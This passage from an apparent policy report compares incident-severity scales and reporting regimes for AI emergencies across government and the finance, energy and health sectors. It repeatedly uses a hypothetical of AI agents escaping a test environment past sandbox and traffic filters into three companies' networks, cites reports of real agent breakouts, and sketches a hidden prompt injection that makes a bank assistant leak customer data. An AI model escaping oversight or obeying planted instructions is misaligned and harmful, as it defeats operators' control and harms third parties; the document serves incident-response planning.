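| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

The category determines who leads the response and how much attention the victim gets. In category 4, for example, the victim gets advice and possibly a series of meetings, with their frequency depending on the severity. This is more useful to a duty officer than the American system, in which a level makes certain responses available and a committee chooses among them.

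If the retailer is a large company and the other two are medium-sized, the agents' escape falls into category 4 or 5. Here too, the damage is small and so is the response. But the phrase "considerable risk" gives the NCSC more discretion than the American formula gives CISA. If its analysts thought that the agents, still at large, endangered essential services, they could raise the incident to category 3 before any of those services failed. They would have to interpret "cyber attack" broadly, because nobody ordered the agents to attack.

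Two other scales have a different audience. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a body outside government, ranks incidents from 1 to 5 by factors such as the number of people affected and the financial cost, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). Peterson (2026), in *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation*, proposes a score from 0 to 10 for incidents in industrial control systems. Specialists would vote on it online, and the public would have the result within 12 hours of the first report. He wants the score to help neighbours, journalists and elected officials quickly judge whether an incident deserves their attention, and he says it isn't meant for the company under attack.

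Neither scale triggers any action. A public score can still help in an AI emergency, because the word "AI" alone may make a small event sound enormous. But the three companies would score near the bottom of both scales, and a reader might reasonably conclude that little had happened.

### The OECD counts what could have happened

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published definitions in 2024 that set different thresholds. An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A *serious AI incident* involves death or serious harm of one of these kinds. For infrastructure, the disruption must be both serious and irreversible.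 An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and a *serious AI hazard* is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The agents' escape is arguably an ordinary incident, because copying confidential documents probably violates somebody's legal rights. It may also be a serious hazard, a label that describes the failure of control much better than the American score or the British category does.

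Nobody has to apply the label, however. The OECD wrote the definitions so that governments and researchers could compare events. It maintains a public monitor of incidents and hazards drawn from news reports, but it has no on-call staff to assess incidents as they happen. A government that adopted the terms would still have to decide who judges what is "plausible", and people often disagree sharply about this. One expert may see three break-ins as a precursor to disaster, while another may see them as the result of a badly configured test.

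### What a nuclear-style scale would add

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is a model for rating failures that hurt no one. It runs from 1 to 7, with a level 0 for deviations with no safety significance, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. National officials assign the level for events in their own country.

They judge an event in three areas: its effect on people and the environment, what happened to the radiation barriers inside the plant, and *defence in depth*, the layers of protection that should have prevented an accident. An event that harms nobody can still reach level 3 for defence in depth if almost all the layers failed and an accident was avoided by luck.

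In the agents' case, the developer's layers of protection might be the closed test environment, the filter on outgoing traffic, the monitoring and the ability to shut the agents down. The first two failed, the third worked two days late, and the last worked. On a scale built like the nuclear one, that could be level 1 or 2. If the shutdown had also failed, the event would be level 3, whether or not anyone had lost a document. That same change raised the score on the American formula from 29 to 37.

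There are good reasons not to copy the scale outright. Nuclear engineers know in advance which barriers a reactor has and can measure a release of radiation, but AI developers have no agreed list of barriers, and an agent that gets past one may get past others the same way. A developer could also improve its rating by claiming extra barriers that exist only on paper. The scale caps events without consequences at level 3, which may be too low for AI because an agent that no one can stop might do damage later.

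The nuclear scale would also be a poor trigger for emergency action. Its purpose is to tell the public how serious an event is, and a sound rating takes time. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 5 within a week of the March 2011 tsunami and raised it to level 7 only after a month. The government had ordered the first evacuations on the evening of the tsunami, based on the state of the reactors.

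### An incident as a hole in the safety argument

A more radical proposal defines an incident without reference to its consequences. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would require a developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier AI system to the public, a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger, with evidence for every claim. One claim might be that the system can't help a technically skilled person without security training find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in the developer's national security case.

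Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. He argues that incident regimes in those fields have clear criteria and include near misses, and that an AI regime should do the same. Under his proposal, the developer identifies the incident and notifies a government agency within 24 hours. The agency can coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness it finds. No rating on the existing scales triggers a response nearly this extensive.

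The agents' escape is the kind of event his definition should cover. If the developer had claimed that its agents could not leave the test environment, the escape disproved that claim, whether or not it caused any damage at the three companies.

As written, though, the proposal would not cover this incident, because it applies to incidents caused by systems already released to the public, and these agents were in a test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases earlier, to cover internal use. Several of the escapes and break-ins of 2026 happened in training or testing, which is a strong argument for doing that.

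Another weakness of the definition is that developers write their own cases, and few events would contradict a vague one. If the company never claimed that the agents would stay put, it could say that nothing had weakened its case. The government would need to prescribe at least some of the claims, such as that the operator can stop the system at any time.

The definition also has no severity levels. A research paper describing a slightly better way around a chatbot's safeguards weakens a claim, and so does an agent loose in a power company's network. Both count as incidents, and the agency must decide for itself which one needs an urgent response. Ortega's definition therefore works better as a rule for what enters the system than as a severity scale.

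### Low thresholds and high ones

Critics of a low threshold worry that it would produce too many false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year about strange behaviour by AI systems, and five of them are early signs of something dangerous. A low threshold might flag 95 per cent of the dangerous reports and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Responders would then face about 100 false alarms for five real ones, and after a few months they would probably stop treating alarms as urgent. A stricter threshold that flags only 1 per cent of the harmless reports would cut the false alarms to about ten. If it caught only 60 per cent of the dangerous reports, it would miss two of the five.

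These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever real emergencies are rare. False alarms also cause harm outside the agency. A developer may have to switch off a service that hospitals use, and companies that report in good faith may be more guarded next time.

With a high threshold, by contrast, the warning may come late, as it did with ARTEX. The delay could be worse with AI agents, because the first visible harm may come long after the operator has lost control. Level 3 requires the likely effect to be demonstrable, and by the time the consequences are demonstrable, containment may be much harder.

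Different responses can have different thresholds, although much of this dispute assumes that one threshold has to trigger everything. Officials can call the developer, order it to preserve logs and privately warn likely victims on thin evidence, because these steps cause little disruption. Shutting down a widely used model or calling ministers together is much more disruptive and should require stronger evidence. Everything that Ortega's definition would catch would then meet the low threshold for the first group of steps, while the second group would have a high threshold.

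The American rules for federal agencies already work a little like this. CISA asks for a best estimate within an hour and updates afterwards, and it moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process to avoid delaying the first notice. In an AI version, agencies should also report within that first hour whether the operator can stop the system now. If the operator can't or isn't sure, the case should go to a senior official regardless of its score.

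No government appears to have published a threshold specifically for declaring an AI emergency. The American level 3 and the British category 1 are thresholds for cyber incidents, so an AI event reaches them only if it resembles a cyber incident and causes or threatens enough harm. The OECD's "disaster" category is the closest in wording, but it has no legal effect. If AI agents broke into three companies' systems and the agents' developer admitted it could not recall them, an official who wanted to treat this as a national emergency would have to argue for it without a published AI criterion.

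## What does the US government–industry playbook for AI ask people to do?

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) a month after the draft national plan, which never mentions AI. In the playbook, CISA mainly asks companies to tell it what they know, early and in detail. The agency wrote it primarily for members of its industry partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), but any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI can send in a report.

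The playbook defines an *AI cybersecurity incident* as an event that, "without lawful authority", actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI enables or creates, or of the information on them. The wording closely follows the statutory definition of an ordinary cyber incident. A thief who copies a model breaches confidentiality, and someone who slips false records into its training data damages its integrity.

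### What a company sends

Suppose a bank has an AI assistant that reads documents customers upload. A hidden instruction in one document causes the assistant to send other customers' account details to a stranger. The bank takes the assistant offline and opens CISA's checklist, which has nine parts. The answers in the right-hand column are invented.

| Part of the checklist | What CISA wants to know | What the bank might send |
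|---|---|---|
| Description | Incident, attempt or vulnerability; first-hand or not; how certain | A confirmed incident that its own staff found |
| First detection | Way in, times, traces the attacker left | The uploaded file and the address that received the data |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws under attack, and flaws that worry the company before anyone attacks them | The assistant obeys text in uploaded files |
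| AI systems affected | Model name, version, task, source and training data; agents and outside platforms in use | A vendor's model and the tool that let it read accounts |
| Users or victims | Numbers, location, data lost, severity; outside systems the model could reach | 400 customers; the assistant could also reach the payments system |
| Broader impacts | Spread to other systems, suppliers or infrastructure | Other banks buy the same assistant |
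| Mitigations | What the company has done, including rollback of a model | Assistant offline, older version in testing |
| Attribution | Known or suspected attacker, techniques, tools, confidence | Unknown |
| Technical data | The hostile prompt with the model's response; links to earlier attacks | The hidden instruction and the assistant's reply |

Security teams already collect most of this after any break-in. The details about the model and the text of the hostile prompt are new, and they are probably what other banks would want most. CISA accepts incomplete reports, which is sensible because the bank may not know for weeks who attacked it.

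JCDC members send the checklist by email. They can also report incidents or vulnerabilities through CISA's encrypted web form, and CISA asks members who use the form to email a JCDC representative as well. Working attack code that isn't yet widely known should go through CISA's separate page for reporting vulnerabilities, because it is too sensitive for the ordinary channel.

The agency revised its general incident form on 9 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the revised form records attackers' behaviour in the standard terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, so that staff can connect incidents that look unrelated. This could help with attacks like those involving ARTEX, a single tool used by many separate criminals, if victims fill in the form.

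The sender also chooses who else may see the information, using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels common in cybersecurity. Red restricts it to named recipients. Amber lets recipients share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, and a stricter version excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within the security community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. If a company labels everything red, CISA will find it hard to warn anyone else.

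### What CISA does with it

CISA's staff first triage the report. They check it, compare it with other information, add context and remove details that would identify the source. They may then publish a warning or pass one privately to companies, other agencies, states or foreign governments, within the limits of the label. During this process, they can talk further with the company's analysts if the matter needs more work.

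In the bank's case, CISA could look for other banks using the same assistant, tell them what to search for in their logs and work with the vendor on a fix. The playbook also lists acting against the attackers' infrastructure and offering help directly to victims. CISA calls this stage "enhanced coordination". Unlike the similarly named "enhanced coordination procedures" under the 2016 directive on significant incidents, it can begin without a severity rating.

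CISA's summary of the playbook gives no deadline to the company or the agency for any of these steps. A bank that makes a report can't tell from the summary whether its competitors will hear about it within a day or a month. This is a serious omission given how fast the ARTEX attacks moved.

### Two exercises in 2024

The playbook grew out of two tabletop exercises. CISA held the first in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 specialists from companies and from American and foreign agencies. They worked through a cybersecurity incident in a system that used AI and discussed what information they would share and with whom. The second took place that September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and simulated an incident in the financial sector.

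According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to learn what information a conventional incident report would miss and how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators adopting AI in their own operations tested a draft of the playbook. CISA says it used lessons from the exercises in the playbook, but its account doesn't link any particular change to either exercise.

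The exercises covered more than the playbook that came out of them. One of their aims was to find weaknesses in industry and government incident response plans, and the playbook's working title was "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook". The published version is mostly about sharing information. An exercise like this can show that a company doesn't know whom to email, but it is a poor test of whether the company would send that email during a real breach, when its lawyers are involved.

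### What the law protects

Those lawyers would worry that a competitor might request the report under freedom of information rules, or that a regulator might use it to fine the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses both concerns. The Act is usually abbreviated as "CISA 2015", which is unrelated to the agency's name.

The act allows companies to share two kinds of information for a cybersecurity purpose, notwithstanding any other law. A *cyber threat indicator* is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a malicious address or a method of defeating a security control. A *defensive measure* is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Companies get several protections if they follow the rules:

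- The government can't release the information under the Freedom of Information Act, and regulators can't use it for enforcement.
- The company doesn't waive legal privilege by sharing it.
- Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes.
- The company has protection from lawsuits over the sharing. When it shares with the federal government, this depends on using the process that the Department of Homeland Security runs, so a company that prefers to call another agency should check first.

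The act also authorises companies to monitor their own networks and protects them from liability for doing so, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). It also allows them to operate defensive measures, but without the same liability protection.

These protections have limits. The company must first remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. The bank's customers could still sue over the leak, because the act protects only the sharing of information. CISA also says explicitly that information about AI qualifies only if it fits one of the two statutory categories. The hidden instruction in the bank's document should qualify as a method of defeating a security control. A developer's test results showing that its model has become good at hacking probably wouldn't qualify, at least until somebody uses the model to hack.

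In a November 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, relayed experts' view that this uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) adds that, according to the GAO, threats specific to AI are difficult to report under the law because Congress passed it before generative AI existed.

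### Is the law in force?

It was in effect in the first days of December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Congress appears not to have passed a further extension by 4 December.

The original act expired on 30 September 2025 after ten years. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, during a government shutdown, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The February law renewed them retroactively and kept them in force until the end of September, according to Wiley Rein. Congress then extended them into December through a stopgap budget.

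The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would renew the law until 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the bill would also add a definition of AI and require the government to keep the ability to share threat information in real time. But in July, a 50 to 46 Senate vote fell short of what was needed to begin debating that chamber's own version. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain after the November elections, mainly because of disputes over military spending and Iran.

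Companies may still share information after the act lapses, but its protections don't cover what they share then. Congress could again renew the protections retroactively, but a lawyer advising the bank on 12 December could hardly count on that.

The practical effect of a lapse is less clear. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the 2025 lapse had a limited effect on actual sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for sharing threat data, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had seen little change without a long-term renewal. Thirty-five business associations nonetheless told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the law.

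Daniel's observation deserves more weight than the associations' warning, because the associations were lobbying for the bill. But his observation comes from people who already share routinely, and everyone expected Congress to restore the law. A company reporting an embarrassing AI incident for the first time has no habit of sharing and has more to lose.

### Events the playbook leaves out

CISA excludes "AI safety topics" from the playbook, meaning risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and tells organisations to handle those under their own procedures. The boundary is awkward because an attack on a hospital's diagnostic model is both a security breach and a risk to patients. The hospital could use CISA's checklist for the breach but would need other guidance on the risk to patients.

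The definition also fits attacks on AI better than attacks carried out with it. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, each victim suffered an ordinary cyber incident, but the misuse of Claude is hard to describe as a breach of an AI system. Anthropic's logs could still contain cyber threat indicators, so the 2015 law may protect a report of the misuse even though the playbook doesn't clearly call for one. The definition also excludes a power cut that takes an AI service offline, or an update that makes it give wrong answers, unless someone acted unlawfully.

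Control incidents fit the playbook worst. In the example where agents escaped into the ordinary office networks of three companies, nobody had attacked the AI system. The three companies could report the break-ins through CISA's general form. For the developer, the section about a "malicious actor" would be about its own product.

It could use parts of the checklist anyway. CISA asks for a list of the outside systems to which the model may have had direct access, which responders would need to find other victims. But the checklist has no specific line for whether anyone can stop the agents. The closest is a line for the status of mitigations.

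CISA's list of actions in the playbook begins once information has arrived, so the playbook isn't a response plan, even for the incidents it covers. The company has to decide for itself whether to switch off a model, how to preserve its logs and who runs the service in the meantime. The developer guidance of October 2026 covers those steps in more detail.

### Would people share more if they had to?

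CISA has no power to compel anyone through the playbook and says every action under it is voluntary. One advantage of a voluntary playbook is speed, as CISA published this one seven months after the first exercise. By contrast, Congress ordered a compulsory reporting system for critical infrastructure in 2022, and the White House was still reviewing the final rule in November 2026.

Companies may also be franker when a report can't lead to a fine. Legally required reports tend to be short, lawyer-approved statements, whereas CISA wants the hostile prompt, the model's response and unconfirmed suspicions. WilmerHale reports that the Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million indicators and defensive measures with private organisations under a voluntary information-sharing law in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. The count is a poor measure of usefulness, because one indicator may be a single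 internet address that the attacker abandons the next day.

Better evidence comes from the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Wiley Rein credits voluntary cooperation with containing the group in the United States and getting information to 80 other countries. The firm advises companies that benefit from the law, but the FBI has also praised the cooperation.

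Under a voluntary system, the companies with the most to hide report the least. A developer that reports an escaped agent gets bad press and worries its customers, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The 2015 law reduces the legal risk of reporting but not the embarrassment. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Some may have told the government privately before that, but a voluntary system can't guarantee it.

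At its meeting on 12 November 2026, the president's AI task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Ten days earlier, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) pointed out that CISA, the agency that would receive many of those reports, has no seat on the task force. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

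A legal duty to report would work best for establishing that an incident has happened, because a reluctant company would otherwise conceal it. The playbook is a better way to obtain the details, which are hard to specify in a regulation and easy for a company to withhold while still complying. The two could work together if companies that had met their legal duty could share everything else through a protected channel. That channel already exists, but the law behind it may expire within days, and the reporting duty for critical infrastructure is still awaiting approval.

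### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out what should come next. It recommended three main steps on incident response and information sharing:

- NIST should work with industry to include AI in response standards, in good practice and in the technical equipment of response teams.
- CISA should revise its playbooks for federal agencies, which date from 2021, to account for AI systems. Security chiefs would have to consult their agency's AI and privacy officials during an incident.
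- The Department of Homeland Security should set up an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), together with NIST's AI centre and the National Cyber Director.

NIST has made the most visible progress, with its workshop and the joint guidance of October 2026. It is unclear whether CISA has finished revising the federal playbooks. That revision would matter because an agency's security team may know how to isolate a server but not what depends on the model running there, which the AI official is more likely to know.

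The AI-ISAC, an information-sharing centre like those that banks and utilities already have, is late. It would let developers share information about attackers who move to another model when their accounts are closed. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and told reporters he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he wanted to "get that relationship right". The centre appears not to have launched by early December.

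In summer 2026, the administration created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI tools discover, under an executive order of 2 June. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. AI tools can find flaws faster than people can check them. Gold Eagle therefore screens reports, removes duplicates and passes valid ones to CISA's existing system for coordinating repairs, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

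Gold Eagle helps prevent attacks, but it handles vulnerabilities rather than incidents. A bank could report the flaw in its assistant there but would still need the JCDC channel to report that someone had exploited it. The clearinghouse also relies on the 2015 law. Industry associations said in a July 2026 letter that the administration had made clear the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without that law, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

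A report covered in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) recommends designating AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. Developers would then have a federal agency responsible for their industry, as power companies have the Department of Energy, but the designation alone wouldn't require them to share information with it.

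## What plans exist for AI-driven outages in finance, energy and health care?

Banks, power companies and hospitals would turn to their own sector's arrangements long before a national committee met. In the United States, each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors has a lead department and an industry council that works with it, according to slides from ACCE (2026), a society of clinical engineers. The Treasury leads for finance, the Department of Energy for power, and Health and Human Services for hospitals. All three sectors have outage plans and some guidance on AI, but none appears to have a finished plan for an outage that starts in an AI system.

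### Why the CrowdStrike outage was the easier kind

The best-documented failure of a shared supplier is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, fewer than 1 per cent of those running Windows. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Health care lost $1.94 billion of that and banking $1.15 billion, together 57 per cent of the total. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found disrupted network services at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, about a third. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked which of those hospitals ran its software.

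An AI developer whose model many firms use could cause damage on a similar scale. A bank can't easily switch to another model during an outage, because it has tested its instructions and controls on its current one.

In other respects CrowdStrike was the easier kind of failure, because the blue screens showed everyone within minutes that something was wrong. The repair took longest, because technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand. With a hosted AI model, the supplier can restore the old version for all its customers at once, but they may need weeks to find out which payments, loan refusals and discharge letters were wrong.

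Anthropic had a mild failure of this kind in August and September 2025, when three technical faults degraded Claude's answers over several weeks while the service kept running. One fault put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Another sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and in its worst hour affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. The company said its routine tests did not catch the problem.

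Staff may also have lost the skill to work without the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced an AI aid for spotting precancerous growths. Doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the aid was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop, but an outage would similarly leave doctors who are used to the aid working without it.

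### The EU's rules for finance

Finance has the most detailed rules, especially in the European Union. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies to report major technology incidents to their national supervisor. This applies even when there was no attacker, so an AI failure can count.

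The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds and doesn't mention AI. A firm first asks whether the incident affected a critical service, such as payments or any other activity that needs a licence. An incident that did is major if someone maliciously broke into the firm's systems and may have caused data losses, or if it passed at least two of six thresholds, which cover the customers and transactions affected, reputation, duration, spread across borders, data and cost.

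A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classing an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The national supervisor passes the details to the EU's three financial supervisory authorities and the European Central Bank, which can alert other countries.

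The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents that firms reported in DORA's first year. About half were system failures and only 10 per cent were cybersecurity incidents. Failures at outside parties, including technology suppliers, caused 29 per cent. The total overstates the number of separate events, because every bank hit by the same failure files its own report. It also leaves out the roughly 15 per cent of incidents for which no final report had arrived by the cut-off date.

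DORA also gives the EU authorities direct oversight of suppliers they designate as critical. The authorities began their selection with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the first list had 19 suppliers, including cloud companies, data centres and network providers. The overseers can inspect these companies, demand information and recommend changes, and those that refuse to cooperate can be fined. These powers are for routine supervision and don't put the overseers in charge of repairs during an outage.

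No company that mainly develops AI was on the list at the start of December 2026. The EU official who directs the oversight expects AI companies to meet the criteria but gave no date, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are already on the list, so the overseers have some reach over a bank's AI model when the bank rents it through one of them, but much less when the bank buys directly from the developer.

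The EU has a separate coordination framework, the EU-SCICF, for a crisis that threatens the whole financial system. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors such threats, recommended it, and the supervisory authorities announced in July 2024 that they would set it up, according to the European Banking Authority's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* (2024). Members alert one another to a possible systemic incident and share what they know. If the risk materialises, they discuss its impact and agree on what each authority will do. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2025), a standing forum tests the procedures and prepares an ad hoc group that would manage the crisis.

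The factsheet *The Systemic Cyber Incident Coordination Framework* (2024) covers major cross-border technology incidents as well as cyber threats, so an AI supplier's failure could qualify. But it doesn't mention AI or give a threshold for entering crisis mode.

### Washington, London and the Financial Stability Board

The arrangements elsewhere depend more on officials' judgment.

| Body | Who activates its arrangement | What follows | AI |
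|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | The Treasury, which chairs a committee of federal and state financial regulators | Regulators compare what they know and coordinate decisions; an industry council and a sharing centre do the same among firms | A general arrangement for any disruption; a separate Treasury report of March 2024 covers AI and cyber risk |
| Bank of England | The Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority or the finance ministry can each invoke the Authorities' Response Framework | They assess the disruption together and agree on actions and public statements | A general arrangement for any major disruption |
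| Financial Stability Board, a forum of national authorities | Nobody, because it has no operational role | It published a common format for incident reports in April 2025, so a bank can give several authorities the same facts | It warned in November 2024 about dependence on a few AI suppliers |

The British framework is probably the easiest to activate, since any one of three authorities can activate it without waiting for a measured loss. That would help in an AI failure, when loss figures may come late.

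Britain also has a law for overseeing critical suppliers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet designated any, and asked regulators to run AI-focused stress tests. The regulators' more recent advice on AI contingency plans addresses a different risk, that AI advances could weaken lenders' encryption. Around the start of December the banking regulator urged lenders to prepare for this, according to Reuters.

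Most of these plans assume that a firm can move its work somewhere else. When a storage fault stopped the euro area's main payment system for about ten hours in February 2025, its operators switched to a second site and checked the data before resuming. A second site wouldn't help a bank whose backup uses the same faulty model. The bank would need to switch to a different model, simpler rules or human staff, and it would have to test that substitute before the outage.

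### Manual operation in energy

Energy has the clearest advice on working without AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance for operators of essential services from nine security agencies in seven countries. *Operational technology* means the computers that run physical equipment, such as turbines, pumps and valves.

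Suppose a power station uses a machine-learning model to adjust a generator's cooling. Before installing it, the operator should set a limit on how poor the model's results can get before the plant stops using it. Staff should know how to check the model against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, the machine's vibration or what they can see and hear. If the results fall below that limit, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. The steps for bypassing or replacing the model belong in the plant's safety procedures and its incident response plan, which should cover both attacks on AI and AI failures.

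The operator activates all of this itself, without a committee or severity rating, which suits equipment that can overheat in minutes. CISA and its partners also recommend buying systems that can run on site without a constant internet connection and letting the operator switch AI features off, both of which would help if the supplier had an outage. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

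The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, but they don't suggest how often a plant should practise manual operation or how many people it should keep to do it. The guidance is voluntary, and a utility that has cut its night shift because the software works well could still nominally follow most of it.

Manual operation worked in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews still knew how to run the grid by hand, so they drove to the substations, closed the switches and restored power within about six hours.

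The guidance also addresses one operator at a time. If fifty power stations bought the same cooling model, each might switch to manual control without knowing about the others. The agencies do ask buyers to require vendors to disclose any sign that an AI product can give improper advice, but disclosure depends on the contract.

Once customers lose power, the ordinary rules for electricity outages apply. An American utility must report certain events to the Department of Energy within an hour, such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts or more that lasts at least 15 minutes. The department then leads the federal response. Utilities must report these losses whatever the cause, so the rule covers outages caused by a faulty AI model as well as by a storm, but it applies only after power has been lost.

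The industry rehearses such emergencies in GridEx, an exercise that the North American grid regulator's information-sharing centre has run every two years since 2011, most recently in November 2025. Utilities respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks over two days, and executives and officials hold a separate discussion. This is good practice for communication and restoration, but the scenarios start with a deliberate attack. A forecasting model that produced believable but wrong figures would also test how long control room staff take to stop trusting it.

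### A template for hospitals

Hospitals have downtime procedures for when their records system fails, usually using paper forms and telephone calls. For larger events, the sector has the *Coordinated Healthcare Incident Response Plan (CHIRP)* (2023) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, which represents the industry and works with the government. The plan includes criteria for a "disruptive" cybersecurity incident, a governance team with quorum and voting rules, and a section on coordinating command centres. Like other cybersecurity plans, it is poorly suited to a model that simply gives wrong answers.

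The council began separate work on AI. In November 2025 it announced that one of its groups would draft playbooks for responding to and recovering from AI incidents in health care settings, according to *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025). In April 2026 it issued advice on third-party AI. *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026) acknowledges that AI has made hospitals more dependent on outside suppliers. In May the council published a glossary because clinical, technical and legal staff had no shared terms for AI, according to *Health Sector Publishes AI Cybersecurity Governance Framework* (2026).

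The playbook so far is a template of about two pages in an appendix to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's 2026 governance guide. Each hospital can adapt it and decides when to use it. The template is a reasonable start for one hospital with one faulty tool, but it provides no way to alert hundreds of hospitals that they share the same problem, and the council can't make any of them stop using a product.

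### Six hours of wrong answers

Suppose hundreds of banks and hospitals use the same AI model. The company that runs it releases an update at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday and withdraws it at 3 p.m. During those six hours, the model responds at its usual speed and the company's status page shows no fault, but 15 per cent of the answers are wrong.

Two European banks of the same size, each operating in one country, use the model to screen payments for fraud. Half of each bank's daily payments fall within those six hours. The faulty model rates suspicious payments as safe. Bank A notices the fault at ten o'clock, switches the model off and holds all payments for slow manual checks. Bank B doesn't notice the fault. The table applies the main thresholds of the EU regulation to both banks.

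| Criterion | Threshold | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and transactions | Over 10% of the service's customers or daily transactions, or over 100,000 customers | Met: it delays about 42% of the day's payments | Not met: about 7.5% of payments get a wrong rating |
| Reputation | Press coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of rules or loss of important clients | Met: customers complain | Not met: nobody complains yet |
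| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime in a critical service | Met: five hours without screening | Not met: the service never stopped |
| Cross-border spread | Impact in two or more member states | Not met | Not met |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the business or its compliance | Arguable | Arguable |
| Cost | Over €100,000 | Likely, with overtime and compensation | Unknown until the fraud comes to light |

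The 7.5 per cent is half of the day's payments multiplied by the 15 per cent error rate. Five-sixths of that half arrived after ten o'clock, which gives Bank A's 42 per cent.

Bank A did the right thing but has a major incident and must file three reports, while Bank B let the fraud through and, for now, has nothing to file. This is mainly because downtime counts only while a service is "fully or partially unavailable", and a service that gives wrong answers is still available. The data criterion might apply to Bank B, but it refers to "non-authorised" changes, and the bank had authorised the model to write its ratings.

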